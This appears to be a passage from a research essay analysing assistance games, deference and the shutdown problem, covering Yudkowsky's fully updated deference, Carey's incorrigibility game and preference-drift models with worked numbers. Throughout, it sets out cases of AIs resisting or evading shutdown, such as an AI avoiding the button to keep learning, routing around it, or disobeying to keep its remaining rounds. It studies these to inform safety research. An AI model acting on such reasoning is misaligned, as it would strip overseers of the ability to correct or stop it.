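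Suppose U is the sum of two independent parts. The human can judge one part, and the robot's uncertainty about it has a standard deviation of 0.25. The other part has an expected value of zero and never affects anything she says or does, like a long-run side effect that nobody notices. The robot expects the action to be worth 1, with a total standard deviation of 2, so it sees a 31% chance that the action is harmful. If it waits, she will decide using only the part she can judge. The hidden part averages zero whether she agrees or not, so Δ is only 0.000002, the same as if σ were 0.25. The robot therefore has almost no reason to ask, despite the 31% chance of harm.

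The variance of U equals the variance her response would remove, on average, plus the variance that would remain. Only the first part can make waiting worthwhile, and in Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed case that part is zero. The machine may have no idea whether she loves coffee, or hates it and always chooses badly, but both explanations predict the same answer to every question.

A machine with doubts like these acts on the average of the possibilities, as the stationery robot did, so a designer who deliberately left a machine with them would get one that pursues a fixed goal.

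### Familiar decisions and new ones

A machine can know what to do without knowing θ. While the coffee is in the left-hand jar, the machine should hand the woman that jar whether she likes coffee or just likes the jar. Even if it thinks the two explanations are equally likely, it has no reason to ask her which is true. If someone swaps the jars, the right action depends on which explanation is true, so her answer becomes very valuable even though the evidence about her hasn't changed.

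In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' navigation experiment, for example, a human steers a robot around a grid with two areas of high reward. An expert who simply collects as much reward as possible goes straight to the best area and stays there, so the robot learns where the highest reward is "but little else". That is enough as long as the robot can reach the same area, but if something blocked the way, it would have little idea where to go instead.

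The Gaussian formula gives the same result when θ has several components. Suppose a household robot starts with a standard deviation of 2 for each of the woman's preferences about drinks and the garden, and treats the two as independent. After 63 observations in the kitchen, its standard deviation is 0.25 for drinks and still 2 for the garden. If it expects an action in either place to be worth 1, Δ is 0.000002 in the kitchen and 0.40 in the garden. The robot will defer about the garden until it has learned about that too. If new situations keep depending on parts of θ that it hasn't learned, it will keep having new reasons to defer. This is the best argument that uncertainty about fixed preferences could last.

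But the doubt can return only if the machine keeps track of every reward function that fits its evidence, and many methods select just one. Rawat and Rust describe a common way to do this, which is to assume the reward of one action in every situation and let the data determine the rest. If the assumption is wrong, the model can still fit past behaviour perfectly but mispredict behaviour in a new environment. In a small test problem in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024), about 40% of the reward functions that reproduced the experts' behaviour generalised badly to new tasks. A machine that had selected one of those would treat it as certain, with no alternative that could prompt it to ask a question.

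Even a machine that has ruled out none of the alternatives will ask only when a decision depends on something it hasn't learned. After a thousand mornings with the woman in her kitchen, it has almost no reason to ask whether she wants coffee.

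## The argument from fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that a capable enough machine would not stop when someone tells it to, and that it might resist a shutdown even while it is still very uncertain about what people want. Alignment researchers probably cite this argument, set out in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, more often than any other objection to assistance games.

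### Why the AI would yield

Suppose an AI thinks that exactly one of three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, is right, and gives each a probability of 1/3. (A utility function plays the same role here as a reward function.) No single outcome is close to the best for all three. The AI also believes that human behaviour depends on which function is right. If U₂ is right, humans left to themselves will pursue something that scores fairly well on U₂, and the same goes for U₁ and U₃.

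The AI begins to favour U₁ and acts on it. Its programmers then head for the shutdown button. Under the AI's assumptions, they wouldn't do this if U₁ were right, so it rules out U₁ and gives U₂ and U₃ a 50% probability each. Yudkowsky first gives the AI five options. To put numbers on them, suppose that if the AI pursues one remaining function alone, it scores 100 on that function and 0 on the other, and if it splits its effort, it scores 50 on each. Suppose also that humans, who are less capable, score 60 on whichever function is right.

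| Option | Score if U₂ is right | Score if U₃ is right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pursuing U₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch to U₂ | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Switch to U₃ | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Pursue the average of U₂ and U₃ | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Shut down and leave things to the humans | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Shutting down is the best of these, even though the AI is much better than the humans at getting what it aims for. In general, Arbital gives the condition for preferring shutdown to the average as

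½U₂(u) + ½U₃(u) < ½U₂(v₂) + ½U₃(v₃)

Here u is the outcome the AI would produce by maximizing the average, and v₂ and v₃ are the outcomes the humans would produce if U₂ or U₃ were right. The humans will pursue the right function, whereas the AI has to hedge.

Hedging becomes worse as the number of candidates grows. With a thousand equally likely functions that conflict as sharply as these two, hedging scores 0.1 on average, and the AI should yield to any humans who can do better. But the condition can fail, for example if U₂ counts paperclips and U₃ counts staples. A universe of half paperclips and half staples would probably score higher than anything humans are likely to do, so the AI would carry on.

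In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) uses similar reasoning to argue that shutdown may be easier to secure than many people fear. A human's request to shut down is a credible sign that continuing could end in catastrophe, so an AI that preferred to keep running before the request may prefer to shut down after it. For this reason, Thorstad calls CIRL a standard solution to the shutdown problem. His argument is good if the AI has only the five options above.

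### The option to learn first

Yudkowsky adds a sixth option, in which the AI avoids the shutdown, gathers as much evidence as possible about which function is right, and then maximizes that one. Suppose the delay reduces its score by 5. If the AI expects to become certain, it can expect 95 from staying on, against 60 from yielding. If it expects only to reach probability p on its favoured function, staying on is worth 100p − 5, which is better than yielding whenever p is above 65%.

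The AI learned that U₁ was wrong as soon as it saw the programmers move towards the button, and it doesn't have to switch off to use that information.

Scott Alexander makes the same point in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but isn't sure which colour that is. The humans tell it to let them switch it off, because whatever they do afterwards will probably involve a lot of the right colour. The AI instead asks what their favourite colour is, and when they say red, it kills them all and makes red paperclips.

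The off-switch game leaves this option out, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged. Thorstad's argument has a similar gap. A shutdown request gives the AI a reason to drop its current plan, but it could do that and stay on. It would prefer to shut down only if, after taking the request into account, it still expected its next plan to be worse than what the humans would do without it. Yudkowsky asks why it would expect that, since an AI that has just updated on new evidence will normally trust its updated beliefs.

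In an exchange that Alexander published, Russell replied to Yudkowsky that staying on to observe is itself an action and may not be harmless. The AI might be using scarce resources or blocking the train tracks. Unless it is certain that observing does no harm, it should propose to keep observing and let the humans decide, just as in the off-switch game.

That works if the humans judge correctly by the AI's standards. In the example, staying on is worth 35 more than shutting down. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 2% chance that its presence will do 100 points of harm. On average, staying on without asking is then worth 33 more than shutting down, and asking humans who never err is worth 34.3 more, so the AI asks. But if the humans would wrongly stop harmless observation more than about 4% of the time, the AI does better not to ask. The programmers in Yudkowsky's story want to press the button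 because they fear what the AI will do with what it learns, not because they fear harm from observation. An AI that trusts its own learning will count pressing the button as a mistake.

### Foreseeing certainty

In the earlier models, the reason to defer weakens as the AI gathers evidence, which suggests that an AI is safest at the start, when it knows least. Yudkowsky thinks that a capable AI would resist shutdown before it was certain. In the example, it prefers 95 to 60 while still completely undecided between U₂ and U₃. It can't predict which of them it will end up maximizing, but it expects to outperform the humans in both cases.

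This step has two premises, which Arbital calls efficiency and Bayesianism. Efficiency here means that if people can foresee that the AI will eventually want to run things without their interference, a sufficiently advanced AI can foresee it too. Bayesianism means that anyone who can already predict what the evidence will convince them of should believe it now. If someone knows tomorrow's forecast will convince her that it will rain on Saturday, she has a reason to cancel Saturday's picnic today. Yudkowsky thinks the AI would not need to be superhuman to reason this way, and might even be below human level.

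An AI like this would still ask questions and avoid drastic actions while it was learning. It could defer about every particular action and yet refuse a shutdown that would end its learning. Freedman and Gleave's robot behaved like this on a small scale when it disobeyed a shutdown order so that it could keep its remaining 99 rounds.

The result depends heavily on what the humans would do after the shutdown. The score of 60 assumes that they would not build another AI of similar ability. If the AI expected them to soon build an equally capable replacement with the right function, yielding might be worth 90, and even a modest chance of learning the wrong function itself could make it prefer to yield.

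### Behaviour that justifies deference is also evidence

A designer might try to remove the sixth option by making the AI believe that it can't learn which function is right by watching people. Yudkowsky argues that this belief would also remove the AI's reason to yield. The AI yields because it thinks humans would act differently depending on whether U₂ or U₃ is right, so it can learn which one is right by watching them.

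Suppose instead that humans would do the same thing in both cases, and call the outcome h. Yielding is then worth ½U₂(h) + ½U₃(h). The AI could also pursue the outcome with the highest average score on U₂ and U₃. If the AI can bring about any outcome that humans can, the one it pursues will score at least as high on average as h, so yielding is never better. In the example, h could score at most 50 on average, however wise the humans were.

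An intermediate case is also possible. People may reveal what they want only over decades, through what they build and what they come to regret, so their behaviour today might teach the AI very little even though they would eventually do well as measured by U₂ or U₃. An AI in this position could wait and watch for decades. It would have a reason to withdraw if it thought its presence would stop people from finding out what they want, but that is an extra assumption, not part of the argument from uncertainty.

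If no possible observation could distinguish between the remaining reward functions, the AI would pursue their average as a fixed goal, like the stationery robot.

### Whether the fault lies in the prior

The AI's refusal is bad for people only if the goal it ends up with, after all the evidence, differs from what they want. If U₂ is what they really want, an AI that stays on, learns this and scores 95 has served them better than they could have served themselves. Yudkowsky calls the AI's final goal T and the true human utility V, and he thinks T is likely to be very far from V for any prior people currently know how to write down.

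Ivan Vendrov, an AI researcher, objects to this premise. He points out that Yudkowsky's example gives V a probability of zero, which no advocate of utility uncertainty would recommend. He argues that if V is one of the three candidates, the AI should refuse to shut down when it correctly believes that a shutdown would be bad according to V. If that belief is false, the mistake needs an explanation. There may be an error in the AI's code, but that could ruin almost any approach to alignment. Or its developers may have selected it more for effective action than for accurate beliefs, which Vendrov considers a serious worry. He concludes that the real problems are bad priors and the competitive disadvantage of keeping an AI's beliefs well calibrated.

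Including V among the candidates is necessary but not enough. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner fits a person's behaviour exactly as well as the sensible explanation does, so an AI could give her true preferences some probability from the start and still never learn that they are hers.

Russell's objection is close to Vendrov's. He says MIRI's example makes the AI certain of a terrible utility function, and that this could happen only if its prior ruled out everything except paperclips in three colours. Suppose instead that the prior excludes the true function but includes a slightly different one, and that maximizing it still gives people 99.9% of the utility they could have had. Russell thinks this would probably be far better than anything they could achieve unaided.

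Yudkowsky replies that the AI doesn't have to be certain. It stops looking for evidence when more isn't worth collecting, and he expects that by then the average of the remaining functions will be so far from human values that maximizing it would destroy everything people care about. Alexander says he isn't expert enough to settle the dispute, but he thinks Yudkowsky's argument makes sense if the AI could end up with a wrong model of human utility that nobody can correct, and Russell's makes sense if it couldn't.

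An AI can become confident of something false, as the machine that had never heard of cocoa did, but it is much less clear how bad such errors would usually be. Russell's figure of 99.9% depends on the error having small effects, but a small gap in a list of human values can have large effects if the AI sacrifices whatever is missing to get slightly more of everything else. Thorstad, however, argues that an AI that caused an existential catastrophe after an emphatic request to stop would have to be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them, and that anyone who expects this needs to argue for it. He says that his dog doesn't always obey him, but it isn't going to eat him. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano likewise thinks that realistic uncertainty about human wishes is very unlikely to end with an AI murdering everyone, because people obviously don't want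 that. These are good reasons to doubt the red paperclips scenario, but they don't show that an AI would accept correction of a subtler mistake.

That is a serious problem for Vendrov's reply. Designers who discover a fault in the prior will want to edit it. But Arbital points out that the edit would lead the AI to a different final goal, so the AI has the same reason to resist it that an AI with a fixed utility function has for resisting a change to that function. The AI's uncertainty therefore doesn't make it accept correction when the prior is wrong, which is the only case where the designers need to correct it.

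Yudkowsky would like an AI that could believe its prior was so fundamentally flawed that it would reach the wrong answer even after taking the flaw into account. Such an AI could conclude that shutting down was its best choice. He compares the AI's situation to the Death in Damascus puzzle, in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that he will die in whichever city he chooses, Damascus or Aleppo. Some unusual decision theories can represent the man's situation, but Yudkowsky doesn't claim that any of them yields a design for an AI.

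### Getting it right in the limit

Christiano agrees with Vendrov that the difficulty is learning values correctly, but he thinks this is why the argument matters. Many researchers expect designers to write down the wrong prior, or expect the available data to leave human values undetermined. They want AI to be open to correction so that people can survive those failures. Fully updated deference shows that uncertainty can't provide this safeguard, because an AI that has taken in all the evidence is only as good as its procedure for learning from that evidence.

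In an older essay, Christiano called one part of this the "easy goal inference problem", which is to work out what someone wants from unlimited data about her behaviour. He argued that this is still hard, because the AI needs to know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes.

Russell thinks that a method for learning preferences is real progress even if designers must still choose the method. If someone asked for the square root of a trillion-digit number, he argues, nobody would say that writing an algorithm and proving it correct merely moves the problem elsewhere. Yudkowsky accepts that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly simpler than the preferences themselves. But he says that using such a rule makes no progress on shutdown, because an AI with a slightly wrong rule will still extract what information it can from people and then do what the rule implies.

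Someone could accept all this and still be optimistic, because AI may not reach the limit for a long time. Christiano reports from a discussion with Russell that Russell thinks goal inference may be hard in the limit, but that cognitive science may be able to keep pace with AI. People would then have, at every stage, a prior they were happy for AI to act on. Christiano finds this mostly plausible if assistance games only have to work for a brief period, or if AI automates much of cognitive science research.

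This hope avoids the need for a perfect prior, but both of Yudkowsky's other points still apply to it. A capable AI might foresee its final goal long before it had all the evidence, so a distant limit offers less protection than it seems to. And if cognitive science keeps improving the prior, someone has to put the new version into existing AIs, which have a reason to resist the change. Russell's plan looks much safer for AIs that developers can replace without the AIs' consent.

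Christiano also distinguishes an AI that accepts correction because it is uncertain from one that accepts correction because it has learned that people want it to. People want to be able to correct their machines, and an AI could learn this just as it learns that they want coffee. More evidence would then make it more willing to accept correction. Christiano thinks this might work well enough that fully updated deference wouldn't be a big problem, but he isn't convinced that reward uncertainty would be the reason.

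Others accept that deference should end. They think it is unreasonable to demand that a rational agent always let people change its mind and never conclude that they are confused or lying. Once an AI understands human values at least as well as people do, it can treat their objections as evidence, with no authority beyond that. A good reasoner will keep listening to people if they object only when they have good reason to.

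This is consistent, and it may be right about an AI that really knows better. But people outside the AI have to decide whether it does, and a confidently wrong AI would explain away their objections just as a correct one would.

Defenders of this view answer that if people are alarmed when the AI's model gave that reaction almost no probability, the AI should suspect that its model is missing a hypothesis or that human values have changed. A sensible person would suspect this too, but Bayes' rule only moves probability between hypotheses already in the model. The AI would need some way to add new ones, and the basic assistance game doesn't provide one. The next section discusses Ryan Carey's examples of assistants that misread people's objections because of this kind of model error.

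### Preferences that don't rank everything

In the models discussed so far, the human has a single utility function that ranks every option. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) look for a basis for deference that doesn't require such a function.

With a single utility function, they reach the familiar result that a robot with no uncertainty should never defer to a person who sometimes errs. They also simulated 1,000 cases in which a robot learned the person's utility function from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its best estimate of that function never deferred, while robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

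Now suppose the woman in the kitchen cares about taste and sleep, but has no fixed view of how to trade one off against the other. Coffee scores 3 for taste and 1 for sleep, while tea scores 1 for taste and 3 for sleep. Neither drink is better on both counts, so her preferences are *incomplete*, meaning they leave some pairs of options unranked.

Developers who train AI on human preferences usually make people choose one of two answers. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, the woman choosing a drink each morning would weigh taste against sleep a little differently each time. Suppose the weight she gives to taste averages 0.6. She picks coffee whenever it is above 0.5, which is most mornings, and tea on the others. A machine that assumes she has one utility function would score coffee at 2.2 and tea at 1.8, and treat her tea choices as mistakes. Once it was certain of those scores, it would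 stop deferring to her because it wrongly took those choices for mistakes.

If she can say that neither drink is better, the machine can learn two utility functions and compare its options on both. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if she is rational, neither acting nor doing nothing beats deferring on both functions. This holds even if the machine has learned both functions exactly, so more evidence doesn't undermine the result.

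Incomplete preferences are a weak basis for deference, though. Brewing coffee at once isn't worse on both counts either, so the machine may ask her but doesn't have to. A designer would need to add a rule that it asks when the options are incomparable. If she makes real mistakes and the machine has no uncertainty, some alternative always beats deferring, as before. Benavoli and colleagues expect machines to defer more often with incomplete preferences because two functions are harder to estimate than one, but that extra deference comes from uncertainty and would decrease as the uncertainty does.

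For shutdown itself, they propose giving the instruction strict priority over everything else the AI values. An AI built this way would obey even if it expected 95 from staying on and 60 from yielding, because no score on its other values could outweigh the instruction. Its obedience wouldn't depend on uncertainty. However, their model doesn't include time, and they note the philosopher Elliott Thornley's warning that an AI may accept a loss now to manipulate the shutdown button later.

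### A target that stays still

In Yudkowsky's example, the AI doesn't know which of the three utility functions is right, but the right one never changes. Vendrov includes the true utility function among the candidates, Russell expects the AI to converge on it gradually, and Christiano asks whether a learning procedure would find it in the limit. Even the woman with two utility functions keeps the same two. An AI can be fully updated about a person's preferences only if those preferences have stopped changing, so the dispute is about openness to correction rather than to changes in values.

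Suppose that U₂ is what people want now, and U₃ is what they would come to want after another thirty years of experience and argument. The AI learns U₂ correctly and refuses a shutdown so that it can maximize U₂ permanently. Vendrov would ask whether the AI is right that a shutdown would be bad according to the true utility. By U₂ the AI is right, since it will score 95 and the humans would have scored at most 60, but by U₃ its refusal leaves people with nothing. A better prior over fixed utility functions wouldn't help, because the AI has made no mistake about U₂. Yudkowsky's argument also doesn't show that the AI had to stop deferring, because an AI that expected people's values to change might still have had something to learn from them.

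## What a fixed-preference model does when the person changes

The basic assistance game keeps θ fixed, so if people change, the model is *misspecified*, meaning that it differs from the world in a way that updating on evidence within the model can't correct. People do change, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes their preferences as constantly drifting.

In the discussion under *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, one of the post's authors doubts that anyone could remove every error from an AI's model of human behaviour. Assuming a static θ is an unusual error of this kind, because the model can be exactly right for years and then suddenly become wrong.

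### A thousand signals and a change of mind

Suppose a cup of coffee is worth +1 to the woman in the kitchen. The machine receives 1,000 signals of that value (requests, remarks, empty cups), each with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. It starts with a flat prior, which favours no value over any other, so its estimate is the average of the signals. After n signals, the estimate has a standard deviation of 1/√n.

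Then she joins the religious community that abstains from coffee, and a cup is now worth −1 to her. The old signals add up to about 1,000 and m new ones add up to about −m, so the estimate becomes

(1000 − m) / (1000 + m)

| New signals (m) | Estimate | Standard deviation | Machine's probability that she dislikes coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.032 | practically 0 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.031 | practically 0 |
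| 500 | 0.33 | 0.026 | practically 0 |
| 900 | 0.05 | 0.023 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.022 | 50% |
| 19,000 | −0.90 | 0.007 | practically 1 |

After 500 protests, the machine still estimates that a cup is worth 0.33 to her. That estimate is almost 13 standard deviations above zero, so the machine keeps making coffee. The estimate reaches zero only when she has sent as many protests as earlier signals. A machine that had observed her for ten years would need about ten more years to reach that point.

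Even after 19,000 new signals, the machine infers that she disliked coffee all along and that the first thousand signals were misleading by chance, rather than that she changed. If she then went back to coffee, it would need another 18,000 signals to bring its estimate back to zero. Vendrov's remedy of a better prior wouldn't help, because the flat prior already gave −1 and +1 equal weight.

The result is similar in the earlier example with the two tins. If the person prefers coffee for the first 1,000 mornings and then switches to preferring tea, the machine needs about 840 more mornings before it assigns tea a higher probability than coffee of being the person's preference.

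Statisticians and engineers know this problem well. *Non-Stationary Learning of Neural Networks with Automatic Soft Parameter Reset* (Galashov, Titsias and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a two-dimensional Gaussian belief that has become so narrow that it adjusts slowly after the true parameters jump. Recommender systems have the same problem when readers' tastes change, and *Topic-Level Bayesian Surprise and Serendipity for Recommender Systems* (2023) handles it by setting a minimum variance. In an experiment in *BAM* (2022), the true parameter rose and fell in a regular wave. Ordinary Bayesian updating settled on the wave's average with extremely low variance, so an assistant that updated this way would be very sure of a preference the person held only in passing.

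### How the machine reads her protests

Every protest lowers the machine's estimate by the amount that would be correct if her preferences never changed. Under that assumption, 500 protests after 1,000 friendly signals can only mean that many of the signals were wrong. With its estimate at 0.33, the machine treats the average protest as 1.33 too low and the average friendly signal as 0.67 too high.

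This should raise suspicion, because if a cup were worth 0.33 to her, the average of those 500 protests would be about 30 standard errors from its expected value. But every value of θ fits the protests badly, and Bayes' rule can only shift probability towards the one that fits least badly.

A machine that also estimates how noisy she is can account for the misfit by raising its estimate of the noise variance from 1 to about 1.89. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, found this pattern in simulated learners that couldn't represent change. When the quantity they were tracking changed faster, these learners attributed the change to noise and learned more slowly, when they should have learned faster. In an assistance game, an AI also has less reason to defer to someone who makes more mistakes, so her protests could weaken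 the machine's reason to defer to her.

Asking her would settle the matter, but the machine calculates almost no benefit from doing so. After 500 protests, its deference incentive Δ is about 4 × 10⁻⁴¹, even if it assumes that she never errs. Δ peaks at only 0.009, when the estimate crosses zero. That is below the penalty of 0.01 per question used in earlier examples, so the machine would never ask. It would switch from making coffee she doesn't want to making none without consulting her. If each cup drew one protest, she would have poured away a thousand cups by then.

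### When she orders it to stop

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that an explicit shutdown order may not help if the AI's reward model contains a mistake, even though such an order might seem harder to misread than a protest.

In Carey's game, an AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and tells the AI what to do. There is a 10% chance that the programmers got a sign wrong, in which case the AI believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. That is more than 1 for either value of θ, so a faulty AI takes the risky action whatever the human orders and whatever it has learned about θ.

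In 5% of games, the AI is faulty and θ is 1, and the outcome is −50. These games lower the expected value by 2.5. The other 95% can raise it by at most 1.9, so the expected value is negative however the human plays.

Carey then adds a shutdown option, worth 0, which the human can call for after the AI has started on the risky path but before any harm is done. This doesn't help, because the faulty AI values carrying on at 2 or 54 and so would not stop whatever it believed about θ. The AI can learn only about θ from the human's order, so the order can't correct its mistake, which is not about θ.

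Hard-coding the AI to shut down on command helps. The human orders the safe action and then, if the AI takes the risky path anyway, orders a shutdown. The outcome is worth 1 with a working AI and 0 with a faulty one, for an expected value of 0.9. But this stops working if the AI can find a route around the button. A faulty AI will take that route because, under its model, nobody could have a good reason to shut it down, but people sometimes make mistakes and someone might press the button by accident.

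Carey considers rewarding the AI for shutting down. If the reward is large, even AIs that are working correctly shut down, and the game produces no value. If the reward equals what the AI expects from continuing, it will accept shutdown when disabling the button has a slight disadvantage, but not when disabling it has a slight benefit, such as reusing the button's parts. Carey prefers a small, separately verified shutdown module that the AI has no incentive to remove, but leaves open how to build one.

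The human's values, θ, are fixed in this game, and Carey's errors are in the AI's model from the start, so applying the results to value change is an inference. The inference seems fair, because Carey says that a wrong prior would cause the same trouble as a wrong sign, and a prior that rules out change is wrong about anyone whose values change. After 500 protests, the kitchen machine would also treat an order to stop as a human mistake.

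The comparison isn't exact, though. The kitchen machine's estimate eventually crosses zero, while Carey's faulty AI would never correct itself. But careful testing might catch a sign error before anyone uses the AI, whereas the kitchen machine would pass every test until she changed her mind.

### Checking whether her orders make sense

An AI with a bad model would be much less dangerous if it could detect that the model was bad. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to do this. In the paper's game, a human gives an order each round and the robot decides whether to follow it. If the human sometimes errs, a robot that infers θ from her orders can do better than one that always obeys. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for her.

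That result depends on the robot having a correct model. In simulations, a robot whose model left out some of the features she cared about obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features erred towards obedience and still did better than blind obedience. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots models that are too rich rather than too simple.

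The check for missing features begins with a trial period of ten orders, all of which the robot obeys. For each order, the robot estimates θ from that order alone and works out whether it would have chosen the same action. If the model has the right features, the two actions should nearly always match. Suppose a robot's model includes only caffeine, and the woman can order a small, medium or large coffee. Wanting less caffeine would explain a small one and wanting more would explain a large one, but neither makes a medium the best of the three. If she keeps ordering a medium because it fits her cup, the repeated mismatch suggests that the model is missing a feature. A robot that fails the check obeys every order from then on. In the simulations, this did better than trusting the faulty model, and the check did not reduce long-run performance when the model was sound.

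The check wouldn't catch a change of values. It ends after ten orders, but the values of the woman in the kitchen changed after a thousand signals. It also scores each order separately. Ordering coffee makes sense for someone who likes it, and declining it makes sense for someone who doesn't, so she could change her mind on the sixth day of the trial and still get a perfect score.

Carey has a different objection. A robot might fail to distinguish two actions, such as shutting down and carrying on. It would then believe it had predicted the person's orders perfectly, so it would pass the check and ignore her shutdown orders forever.

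A designer could keep the check running and compare each new order with everything the robot had learned so far. The check would flag the changed woman within days, and the robot would respond by obeying her, which is what she needs. But the check would also flag an erratic woman, and the robot would go on obeying her mistaken orders. The reason for giving the robot any independence was to avoid those mistakes.

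### When none of the explanations fits

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) built a more general test in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. For every candidate θ, their robot also estimates how closely the person's behaviour follows it, a quantity they call situational confidence. If one candidate explains her behaviour well, its confidence is high. If none does, confidence is low for all of them, so the robot can detect that it has no good model of her.

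In one study, twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot's candidate preferences covered efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When the participants tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot became highly confident in the right candidate in ten of the twelve demonstrations. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, which the robot's model didn't include, the robot spread its belief over all the candidates with low confidence, as intended. But from a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and from those the robot confidently inferred that the person cared about the laptop.

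In a later study, people corrected the robot arm by pushing it while it worked. Estimating confidence reduced unintended learning when they corrected something outside the robot's model, but made no significant difference when the model covered it.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot with low confidence might stop and ask, discard the correction and carry on, or plan with its updated belief. They think discarding the correction may suit some assistive tasks. At the very lowest confidence, the updated belief is the same as the old one, so planning with it also ignores the correction. If a woman's values have changed, the robot should ask, because the alternatives keep it acting on her old preference. Milli and colleagues' robot obeys when its model fits badly, whereas a robot that discards corrections it can't explain disobeys. The safety of detecting a bad model therefore depends on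 what the designer makes the robot do next.

It isn't clear that the test would flag a problem in the kitchen. A dislike of coffee is already one of the machine's candidate preferences, and any single protest fits it. The old and new signals conflict only when the machine combines them, and it can then treat the conflict as ordinary human inconsistency. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their robot can mistake misspecification for slight noise in human behavior.

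Their real-time method for corrections may cope better with change. To keep the calculation fast, it treats the robot as equally uncertain about the person's preferences before every correction, so the thousandth push can move the robot's estimate as far as the first. The robot would therefore adapt quickly to a person whose preferences had changed, but it would respond just as quickly to an erratic person's mistakes if they looked deliberate.

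### Changed, or only erratic?

Suppose a second woman sends the machine the same 1,500 signals in a random order, with the protests scattered among the requests for coffee. She is erratic, whereas the first woman has changed, but a fixed-preference model with independent noise can't distinguish the two cases. Its posterior is the prior multiplied by the probability of each signal, and the order of multiplication doesn't affect the product. The estimate is 0.33 for both women and, if the machine estimates noise, the variance is about 1.89 for both. Bobu and colleagues' method for demonstrations multiplies probabilities in the same way, and Milli and colleagues' check averages over the trial orders, so neither result depends on sequence.

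The signals do distinguish the two women. Piray and Daw point out that change and noise both make observations more variable, but change makes successive observations more correlated, while noise makes them less correlated. The correlation between one signal and the next is about 0.47 for the first woman and about zero for the second. A machine that tracked the order of the signals could also notice the change very early. If a cup were still worth +1 to the first woman, the chance of ten signals in a row averaging −1 or lower would be about one in eight billion. After those ten signals, the fixed model has moved its estimate only from 1 to 0.98.

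People can learn from experience to tell real change from noise. In *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology* (Fang and Piray, 2026), 2,532 participants tried to catch bags of coins dropped by a hidden bird. On average, participants updated their guesses faster when the bird moved around more, and more slowly when wind scattered the bags more. But 315 of them updated more slowly when the bird moved more, as though its movement were wind. Fang and Piray call such learners "volatility-blind", a term that also describes an AI designed to treat θ as static.

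If the machine attended to the order of the woman's actions, it would detect a lasting change in her behaviour, but that wouldn't show that her values had changed. She may be ill for a fortnight, or a houseguest may be answering for her.

She may also still be learning what suits her. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) reports simulations in which an observer watched a learner on a grid but assumed her behaviour was already settled. The observer's final probability for her true reward was only slightly above the initial 4%. An observer that accounted for her learning, but had one detail of how she learned wrong, still gave the true reward at least 20% over a wide range of errors. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees for some ways of inferring a learner's reward and shows that in other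 cases no guarantee is possible.

The woman's early behaviour was misleading if she has been learning, and accurate but now out of date if she has converted. The machine should give her recent behaviour more weight in both cases, but less if she has the flu. To decide which to do, it needs some explanation of why her behaviour changed, and the fixed model can only explain the change as noise.

Telling the machine that she has changed would barely help. Suppose that after ten protests she says, "I've joined a community that doesn't drink coffee." The machine can't represent a change in her preferences, so at best it counts the sentence as the 1,011th signal and lowers its estimate from 0.980 to 0.978.

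## Models in which preferences change by themselves

An assistance game can represent a person who changes if θ gets a time index. θ_t is what she wants at step t, and a rule of change gives the probability of each possible θ_{t+1}, given θ_t. For now, the rule ignores everything the machine does: the woman in the kitchen may stop liking coffee, but nothing in the machine's behaviour makes that more or less likely. (A later section drops this restriction.)

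With a rule for how preferences change over time, a remark from last year is direct evidence of what the person wanted then, but only indirect evidence of what they want now. The machine's uncertainty falls each time it receives a signal, then rises until the next one.

### A taste that drifts

The simplest rule is a random walk. The value she places on a cup of coffee changes between consecutive signals by a random amount with mean zero and variance q. Each signal equals the current value plus independent noise of variance r.

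Let P be the variance of the machine's belief just after a signal. By the time of the next signal, the value has moved and the variance is P + q. The earlier formula for combining a Gaussian belief with a Gaussian observation then gives a new variance of

1 / (1/(P + q) + 1/r) = (P + q)r / (P + q + r)

If q is zero, the variance shrinks towards zero, as before. If q is positive, the variance settles where the information from each signal exactly offsets the drift since the last one. Setting the new variance equal to P and multiplying out gives P² + qP − qr = 0, and the positive solution is

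P = (−q + √(q² + 4qr)) / 2

Further evidence cannot reduce the variance below this level. With r = 1 and q = 0.01, P is about 0.095. If a machine assumed that preferences were fixed, its variance would fall below that level after eleven signals and keep shrinking.

Once the variance has settled, the machine moves its estimate a fixed fraction P/r, here 9.5%, of the way towards each new signal. Suppose the value of a cup jumps from +1 to −1, and the signals average −1 from then on. After m of these signals, the estimate is 2 × 0.905^m − 1, which falls below zero at the seventh signal. After 1,000 signals in favour of the cup, the fixed-preference machine needed another 1,000 against it to bring its estimate down to zero.

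| Drift variance q | Settled variance P | New signals before the estimate crosses zero | Δ while the estimate is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
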